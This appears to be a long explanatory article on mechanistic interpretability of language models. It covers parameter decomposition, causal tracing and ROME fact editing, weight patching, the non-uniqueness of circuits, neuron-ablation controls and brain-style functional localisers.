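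Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with one key piece for "it" and another for "there", mainly in two heads, to help the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". After "she" or "they", the query piece still responds strongly to the verb but is usually unnecessary because there is no matching key. The detector sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

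No query or key piece in this layer was confined to a single head. That is weak evidence by itself, because nothing in the method favors pieces that stay within one head. The ablation is more convincing, at least for attention to recent tokens. But it covers only one layer of a small model, and it doesn't show that the heads do the same thing with the information. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads mostly take different information from those tokens.

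### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction even under damaging ablations. This left 150 pieces, and they followed the two strongest paths through them.

One path starts at "princess", where pieces in the first MLP block respond to the word. Pieces in the last attention block then carry information about gender to the position of "lost". Removing one of these attention pieces from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and runs through the third MLP block, where pieces that detect a verb raise the scores of pronouns.

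Without the damaging ablations, the same search keeps only six pieces, almost exactly those on the two main paths. With everything else switched off, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. This would be an excellent circuit by the usual standard of faithfulness, but when the researchers switched some of the other pieces back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the set of 150, it fell only to 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer but can't suppress the alternatives that other parts of the model would produce.

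Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers usually test them by ablating everything else at once. The true number of pieces for this prediction may still be below 150. A search on a single prompt can exploit the noise in that prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to evaluate whole decompositions on many texts together.

They repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 pieces, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. The original pieces that carry female gender were missing. A search that used no damaging ablations again left six pieces, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his". Male pronouns seem to be the model's default, which it overrides when it detects a female subject.

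### Editing one piece by hand

Because a piece's two directions have separate roles, we can change its output without changing which inputs it responds to. In the matrix [2 0; 0 3], suppose we replace the second piece, [0 0; 0 3], with [0 4; 0 0]. The input (0, 1) now gives (4, 0) instead of (0, 3), and (1, 0) still gives (2, 0).

Bushnaq and colleagues used this to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". This was difficult because a colon usually has nothing to do with emoticons. The team found six pieces in the third MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one piece with a direction that raises the score of "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

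They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, and applied LoRA to the same matrix they had edited. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects for the same success rate. With 10 examples, LoRA did better on the tokens around an emoticon but worse on text in general. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, although the decomposition had already required a great deal of training. The researchers also used the decomposition to choose LoRA's examples, by finding where the piece was needed. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The experiment shows that at least one piece has a predictable effect, but not that most pieces do.

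### From pieces to whole mechanisms

The largest model that researchers have fully decomposed with this method is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, in which others have studied neurons and heads. The amount of computation required is part of the reason. Based on its published dimensions, the predictor has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the roughly 52 billion used to train the model. Since computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the model.

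The pieces are also smaller than the parts Braun and colleagues had in mind. A stored fact might involve several matrices in several layers, but each piece belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group pieces that the model tends to use at the same time. Their procedure merges two groups when this shortens the total description of which pieces the model uses, and a setting determines how large the groups become. They did not tune this setting carefully. They rarely used the groups because most single pieces were already interpretable.

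The procedure also compares pieces only at the same token position. In an induction head, the query piece acts at the second occurrence of a word, while the key piece acts just after the first. The procedure could therefore fail to group them, even though each is useless without the other. The results so far describe fragments of mechanisms, most of which researchers still have to join by hand.

There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that counting rank-one pieces makes a computation look more complex if the network happens to split it between two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their own measures as proxies and say these may fail in ways they haven't noticed.

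More fundamentally, a real network may not have definite mechanisms to find. In a toy network, researchers can often work out the parts in advance and check the method's answer against them. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts meeting their requirements would be strong candidates for the true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist. The method also assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. Only a small share of the pieces is needed at each token, which supports this assumption, but different runs disagree, so it is still unclear whether there is one correct set of parts.

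### A new definition of "feature"?

Braun and colleagues think that parameter decomposition can also settle what a feature is. They define it as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Car or cat" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination, and a property could be a feature even if people had no concept for it. On their account, the dictionary entry for Einstein points partly in the direction of physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies in that direction.

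Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three versions of the method, defended this definition in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the basic units of a network are mechanisms, not features. In a comment, Adam Shai replied that this might only replace activations with parameters. He rewrote Sharkey's passage as an argument for "activation decomposition", with mechanisms defined as circuits of activation features, and found that it read just as well. He added that researchers who call features the basic units usually assume that a feature must affect what the network does. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition keeps most earlier ideas and is not yet a new paradigm, but that it differs in important ways and should reduce confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit".

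Shai is right that the definition would work with either kind of mechanism. But weight pieces must add up to the original weights and work in each other's presence, while no similar constraint limits the number of entries in a dictionary of activations. This probably explains why the number of weight pieces didn't grow when there was room for more. But if features are whatever activates the mechanisms, they can't be more definite than the mechanisms, and at present two runs of the method on the same model would give two different lists of features.

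## Is a capability stored where interventions show the largest effect?

Parameter decomposition tries to divide all of a model's weights at once. Researchers who want to find a single fact or skill more often change one part of the model at a time and look for the largest effect. This method can confuse where a fact is stored with where it passes through or where it can be controlled. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The fact is stored in the weights that training adjusted to make the answer possible. Its transit points are the activations that carry the information when the model runs on a particular prompt. A point of control is anywhere a small change alters the answer, and it may not be where the fact is stored.

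### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the "Space Needle" tokens in the prompt, then restored the residual stream's clean value at one layer and one token position at a time.

The score for each restoration was how much it raised the probability of "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

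Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last token of the name, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6. In another test, they restored the stream in a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. The restoration then lost its effect, so the information had to pass through those MLP blocks to influence the prediction.

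"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded from causal tracing that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts. On this account, the blocks take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and attention heads later copy these to the end of the prompt. This is a claim about weights, but causal tracing changes only activations.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

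To test the claim, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by editing one MLP block. ROME treats the block's output matrix W₂ as a lookup table. The neurons' activations form a key, k, and the output W₂k is the value stored under that key. The edit has three steps.

1. Find the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short texts that end with the name.
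2. Find a new value, v, by searching for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key gives the new value:

new W₂ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C describes which patterns of neuron activity are common in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. When the new matrix multiplies k, the fraction cancels and leaves W₂k + (v − W₂k) = v. For example, if we ignore C and W₂ is [2 0; 0 3], k is (1, 0) and v is (0, 5), the edit gives [0 0; 5 3]. The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 5), while (0, 1) still produces (0, 3).

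In tests on thousands of invented facts, editing almost always made the new answer more probable than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to the layer identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

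### Does tracing identify the best layer to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual ones. If tracing finds storage, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact whose effect peaks at layer 18. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they recorded what fraction of the lost probability tracing restored. They then edited the fact at that layer and measured

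rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

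These figures somewhat overstate the case because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variance explained by the choice of layer. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

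Hase and colleagues see some value in tracing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average. But it couldn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Do the two methods answer different questions?

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where to intervene to change the model's output. An edit at one layer might override information that several other layers have added.

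If tracing predicts editing success poorly because the two tasks differ, it should predict better when the editing task resembles tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In the variant closest to tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing then explained about 3 extra percentage points of the variance in editing success when they edited by fine-tuning (further training), but only 0.3 when they used ROME. Even for erasing a fact, where knowing its location should help most, tracing added almost nothing. The difference between the tasks therefore explains only a small part of why tracing predicts editing success poorly.

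There is better evidence that an edit can override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when an intervention changes a single direction in the space of an MLP block's neuron activations. In a simplified case with two neurons, W₂ passes on neuron 2 but not neuron 1. Suppose a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives the activations (1, 0) and one about the Colosseum gives (−1, 0). Replacing the whole first vector with the second has no effect, because only neuron 1 differs. But replacing only the component along (1, 1)/√2 turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Neuron 2, which was zero on both prompts, is now active, so the intervention changes the output through a path that the model wasn't using.

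In GPT-2 XL, researchers found directions in an MLP block's activations that could switch the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, even though replacing the block's entire activation had a negligible effect. A similar intervention closely approximated ROME's edits from layer 20 to layer 35, but its rewrite scores fell below 0.001 when they removed the component that W₂, the block's output matrix, ignores. On the indirect-object task, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers. Random weights store nothing about the task, so changing an answer by intervening on a layer is poor evidence that the layer held the original information.

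*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a similar problem with attention heads. An earlier method had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 heads because their activations distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same with random heads worked much less well. But the comparison put the random heads at a disadvantage, because the vectors came from the same activation statistics used to select the 16 heads. The result was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the selected heads were special.

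Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. Random sets now often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched full fine-tuning. So a comparison with random locations is fair only if researchers optimise the edit at those locations too.

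### Editing studies since then

Researchers still use tracing. The editing method *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers for each model, although the paper cautions that the weights in those layers do not store facts in isolation. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. But the advantage can be small. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of a Gemma 3 model beat editing the last three layers by less than half a point on each of the three main scores.

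*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked tokens over several steps. In both kinds, tracing identified MLP blocks in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, and edits worked well there. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits directly.

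The traced layer can also change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split for rules in GPT-J, where formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in layers 2–4 and specific instances peaked in layers 13–15. Since rewording a prompt doesn't change the weights, either the model stores several versions of the same knowledge or the traced layer isn't where that knowledge is stored.

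Benz and colleagues also used ROME to edit a model's record of Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They converted the residual stream into next-token scores at each layer to see when the answer appeared. "South" first became the top-ranked token at layer 42 in the original model, while "Germany" ranked top by layer 24 in the edited model. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit overrode the usual recall process instead of changing a stored entry within it.

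### Transplanting weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, move weights instead of activations to find where a capability is stored. They take a base model and a copy further trained to follow instructions. They transplant the weights of one attention head or neuron from the copy into the base model, run the base model on the same prompt, and measure how much of the trained behaviour appears.

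A ROME edit shows why patching activations may not reveal where a fact is stored. If ROME edits a copy of GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris, the copy differs from the original in only one matrix, say at layer 18, so we know exactly where the new fact is stored. An attention head at layer 30 of the copy may carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt, and copying that head's activation into the original model could make it output "Paris" too. Copying the head's weights would change nothing, because they are the same in both models, so the head passes the new fact along without storing it.

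Sun and colleagues studied six instructions, such as writing entirely in capital letters. Because a long answer has no single correct next token, they needed an internal score. They ran the trained model with and without each instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen layer. This gave a direction v for the instruction. They chose the layer where adding the direction to the base model best brought out the behaviour. If F is the similarity between v and the model's stream vector at that layer, the score of a part c is the average over prompts of

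(F(base model with c's trained weights) − F(base model)) / (F(trained model) − F(base model)).

For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after the transplant, the transplanted part recovers 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the difference.

Testing every neuron in this way took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took under 30 seconds. It shared 80% of its top 1,000 neurons with the exact method in the smaller model, but only 49% in the larger one.

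### Source, routing and execution

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues then tested these heads and neurons by removing them from the trained model and by transplanting them into the base model.

- Removing a few of the middle heads badly damaged the behaviour, but transplanting them restored little of it. These heads also paid unusually high attention to the instruction. Sun and colleagues infer that they gather and route the signal.
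- Removing the early neurons did damage too, but transplanting them restored much more. They are the candidate sources of the signal.
- Neurons after the chosen layer also had strong effects in both tests. They appear to turn the signal into words, a stage that Sun and colleagues call execution.

The general pattern recurred on the other five tasks, although each relied on partly different heads and neurons. Transplanting the top 5% of parts into the base model recovered a substantial share of the behaviour, and parts chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. This check is useful because it measures the model's written output, not just similarity to v.

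Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the middle heads. In the smallest model, weight patching had also selected an average of 35% of the neurons they found for each head. This supports a link between the two groups, but some agreement is expected because the tracing multiplies weight changes by gradients, much like the quick estimate used to screen neurons.

The early position of the sources is also partly due to the design. F is measured at one layer, so transplanting weights from later layers cannot change it. Sun and colleagues therefore had to rank the later parts by their effect on next-token predictions. They transplanted only the query and output weights of heads, because some models share key and value weights between heads. A head whose key or value weights changed in an important way could therefore score too low, which would make neurons look more important by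 comparison.

A more basic limit is that the method depends on a pair of models, so it locates what the extra training changed, not everything the behaviour needs. The base model can already write capital letters, for example, and any weights it uses for this score zero if training left them unchanged. A change can also be spread over parts that work only together. If training made a neuron produce a signal and a head respond to it, transplanting either one alone might do nothing. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this among the early neurons, where removing a small group caused a sudden collapse that no single neuron could explain.

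### What can someone say about storage?

The table applies these results to claims about a particular part of a model.

| Observation | Reasonable conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a part's activation brings back "Seattle" | Information that helps produce "Seattle" passes through this part on this prompt | The part's own weights store the fact |
| Editing a part's weights makes the model answer "Paris" | The edited weights now contain a change that can override the old answer | The same weights used to store "Seattle" |
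| Transplanting a part's weights gives a base model some of a trained behaviour | Some of what the extra training added is in those weights | The part contains the whole capability |

Removing weights is ambiguous, since it can destroy a stored fact or merely block the route by which the model uses it.

Weight patching comes closest to testing storage, but it is hard to apply to the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A model learns such facts during its original training, so versions saved before and after it learned this one would also differ in many other ways. There is usually no copy that lacks only this fact. Causal tracing and ROME are much easier to use because they work on a single model, but neither can show which weights held the fact before anyone edited the model.

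## Does one behaviour have one location?

More than one set of parts might pass every test for a behaviour. If so, a researcher who reports "the circuit" has found only one of them, and the search method may have influenced which one as much as the model did.

### Parts that take over

The first signs that one behaviour can have several locations came from ablations. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name to the output of GPT-2 small, backup heads started copying it instead. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues used the name "hydra effect" for a more general version, in which later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an important head or layer.

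This self-repair makes a part look less important than it is. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and its backup adds 0.2. If removing the first head raises the backup's contribution to 1.6, the logit difference falls by only 0.6. But self-repair doesn't show that the behaviour has two locations in normal use, since the backup contributes little until something damages the main head. Later studies make the stronger claim that several complete explanations can fit an undamaged network.

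### Every explanation of a tiny network

A large model has too many possible circuits to check one by one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 1.5. An interpretation must also fit what the next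 neurons do, which rules out some combinations but leaves many.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

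The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models are large but also perform many tasks, so we can't tell from these trends how many explanations to expect in them.

The totals are somewhat inflated because two circuits that differ by one dispensable connection count separately. Perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. When a unique explanation is needed, they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit will help, and suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those outside the circuit.

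### Two circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. Like edge pruning, their method learns an on/off switch for each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Connections that are off carry zero, so the circuit has to work alone. Training minimises

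loss = task error + λ₁ × circuit size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap.

Incompleteness is high if the rest of the model can still do the task. The overlap term, which is new, adds up the probabilities that the search will switch on each connection an earlier circuit already uses. This pushes each new search towards a different circuit.

On the indirect-object task, where the model must finish "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by two searches with different random starts overlapped by 18.5%. With the penalty, pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and a Python task overlapped by 5–11%.

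The two circuits share more of their nodes than of their connections, so they differ mainly in how they connect the nodes. Each contains about 70% of the graph's nodes, and 64% of the nodes found in either circuit are in both.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are present and active when the model runs normally, unlike a backup that activates only after damage. Their own completeness test makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though the remaining model contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential to both, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. Either way, the circuits are not two independent ways of doing the task in the intact model.

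### What the search and the ablation contribute

A search over 32,500 switches can find a subnetwork that does a task without finding the one that the full model uses. The risk is greater when the test is easy to pass. Chen and colleagues also repeated two older methods, edge pruning and ACDC, on the same task. They varied the random start for edge pruning and only the order in which heads within a layer were checked for ACDC.

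| Method | Setting | Connections in every run | Connections in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | match all next-token probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge pruning | prefer the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| ACDC | replace signals with values from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC | replace signals with zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |

The circuits agreed much more when they had to reproduce the model's full predictions, and also when the replacement signals came from another prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching full predictions raised agreement because the circuits then included connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That is plausible, but a circuit that must match the full output also has fewer ways to solve the task. The main experiment used the less restrictive option in both cases, scoring only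 the choice between names and using zero ablation.

Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Three of these make up the smallest circuit and were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 and to the output.

This is surprising because Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the right name. In the three-connection circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or key, so the text cannot influence where it attends. The head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this explanation is right, zero ablation has made the head produce the right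 answer instead of suppressing it.

Chen and colleagues use the same circuit to argue that no connection is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is hard to explain when all three belong to one chain. With all three forbidden, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it found good ones when the researchers split the task by the order of the names. However, splitting the task makes it easier, because if the first name is always the repeated one, a circuit can choose the second name without detecting the repetition.

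### A counting argument

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects, and different sets of connections can have almost the same sum. Suppose we choose 10 of 20 connections, and their total effect on one prompt lies between −10 and 10. There are 184,756 possible choices but only 2,001 possible totals when rounded to the nearest 0.01, so many choices must give the same rounded total.

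A realistic test has many prompts, and the circuits must agree on all of them. In the proof, each head and MLP block makes one removable contribution. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so it has 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even with only two distinguishable outcomes per prompt, 157 prompts have 2¹⁵⁷ possible combinations of outcomes, which is more than the number of circuits. Counting alone then no longer guarantees that two circuits will match on every prompt, although matches may still be common because similar prompts tend to have similar outcomes.

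Agreement between two circuits also doesn't make either of them faithful to the model. The theorem assumes separately that both stay close to the full model's output. The theorem shows how low-overlap circuits could arise, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### One computation, many subgraphs

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that differed, but they drew a different conclusion. They had five Pythia models copy the next word of a repeated sequence, and they varied how common the words were in the training data. Four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with three sets of examples for each, gave 75 circuits across the five models.

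In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands shared 36.6% of their connections on average, while circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%. Most of the variation therefore had nothing to do with frequency, and the low overlap between bands does not by itself suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences affected what the circuits do.

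They started with the shared core, the connections selected in all five conditions, and added others from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, these additions helped every band almost equally, raising accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller shared core had lost.

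An interchange intervention supported the same conclusion without relying on the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another prompt, then checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

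Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different subgraphs that carry out the same computation. When several connections can replace one another, ACDC has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement.

Studies that keep whole parts can miss this variation. Pythia-1.4b was about 12% accurate when the researchers kept only the connections common to all five conditions, and about 97% accurate when they kept every outgoing connection from the same parts.

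In the positive control, small transformers either copied an answer or recalled a memorised one. The results show that these tests can detect separate mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. More importantly, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. But these purpose-built models may have clearer divisions than a large language model. The main experiment also treated a connection as one unit at all token positions, so it could have missed two bands using the same connection at different places in the text.

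Chen and colleagues see competing mechanisms where Bayat Makou and colleagues see one, but their evidence conflicts less than their interpretations do. Chen and colleagues made their circuits differ and checked that they gave the right answers, but didn't show that the circuits reach those answers by different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible reasons for variation: an unstable search, several subgraphs that fit equally well, and independent pathways in the model. They have direct evidence for the first two, and say that establishing the third would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

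### Different analysts, different locations

The choice of method can change the reported location even when the model and task stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) imagined two competent analysts documenting a model for regulators under the EU's AI Act. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, varying the search method, the ablation, the score and the prompts, among other things.

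About half of the combinations produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Most of the circuit lay in early layers for 48% of the usable combinations, in late layers for 44%, and in middle layers for the rest. Standardising any one choice did not remove the disagreement. At a fixed circuit size, the reported layer range still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore detect some real structure in the model, but two analysts cannot rely on them to reach the same conclusion.

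Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable, because agreement in their behaviour was barely above chance. This doesn't refute Bayat Makou and colleagues, who relied mainly on ACDC with fixed settings for each model and checked that their circuits preserved most of the model's accuracy. A third of the circuits in Mahale's study had 10 connections, and circuits that small may do the task poorly in different ways.

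A similar problem appears outside transformers. Mamba-2 is a language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of using attention. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads whose gates respond unusually strongly to the token that marks the start of a text. Removing these heads seriously damaged predictions near the start. Removing another set of strongly active heads did at least as much damage, although the two sets had only 13 of 254 heads in common.

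Some less active heads are therefore important too. Removing either set does severe damage, which suggests that the model needs both. If the two sets were interchangeable circuits, removing one should do little harm.

### The Lion King neurons

The same questions apply to small groups of neurons. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", with the probability of "Scar" at 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

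The group affects the answer, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different group would have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this in three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question for the models was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model must identify Simba and then recall Scar.

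For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with values from the question's first step. For the *Lion King* question, the first step is a question about who the main character is. The replacement made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

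In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model was less confident. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative.

Arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the original answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can reverse it, so the group contains three separate subsets that work. If the lead is 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons have the same effects in both cases. The effects in Yavuz's experiment were also close to additive, so finding two separate subsets doesn't necessarily mean there are two mechanisms.

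### A control for content

Finding that selected neurons have a larger effect than random ones is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that mattered for the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons appear to help the model recall capitals.

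Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, a content-matched control. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about Stockholm should have disrupted the answer, but they had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all of these questions, and there was no sign that this signal carried the answer to any of them.

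The neurons in the *Lion King* experiment did better on this control, but not perfectly. Values from a different two-step question typically reduced the original answer's lead by 85–92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer and needs no information about Simba. But when Yavuz used the neurons selected for one question to try to change the answer to another, the lead typically fell by only 9–18%. The neurons are therefore tied to their own question, even though many smaller subsets can change its answer. Yavuz did not run this control on the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B because the model was too large for the available hardware.

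## Do methods from brain imaging find specialised regions in language models?

Circuit searches usually start from a narrow question, such as whether a model completes a sentence with "is" or "are". Neuroscientists have often asked the broader question of whether an ability as general as language has its own place in the brain. Some researchers now use neuroscientists' methods on language models.

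### The functional localiser

A functional localiser identifies a brain region by its responses instead of by anatomical landmarks. Researchers scan volunteers under two conditions that differ mainly in the ability of interest. To locate language regions, they have volunteers read ordinary sentences and strings of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", then select the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences.

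The regions found this way, known as the language network, lie mostly in the frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere. They respond only weakly to non-words, arithmetic and music. People whose brain damage is confined to these regions have serious trouble with language, but most can still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe.

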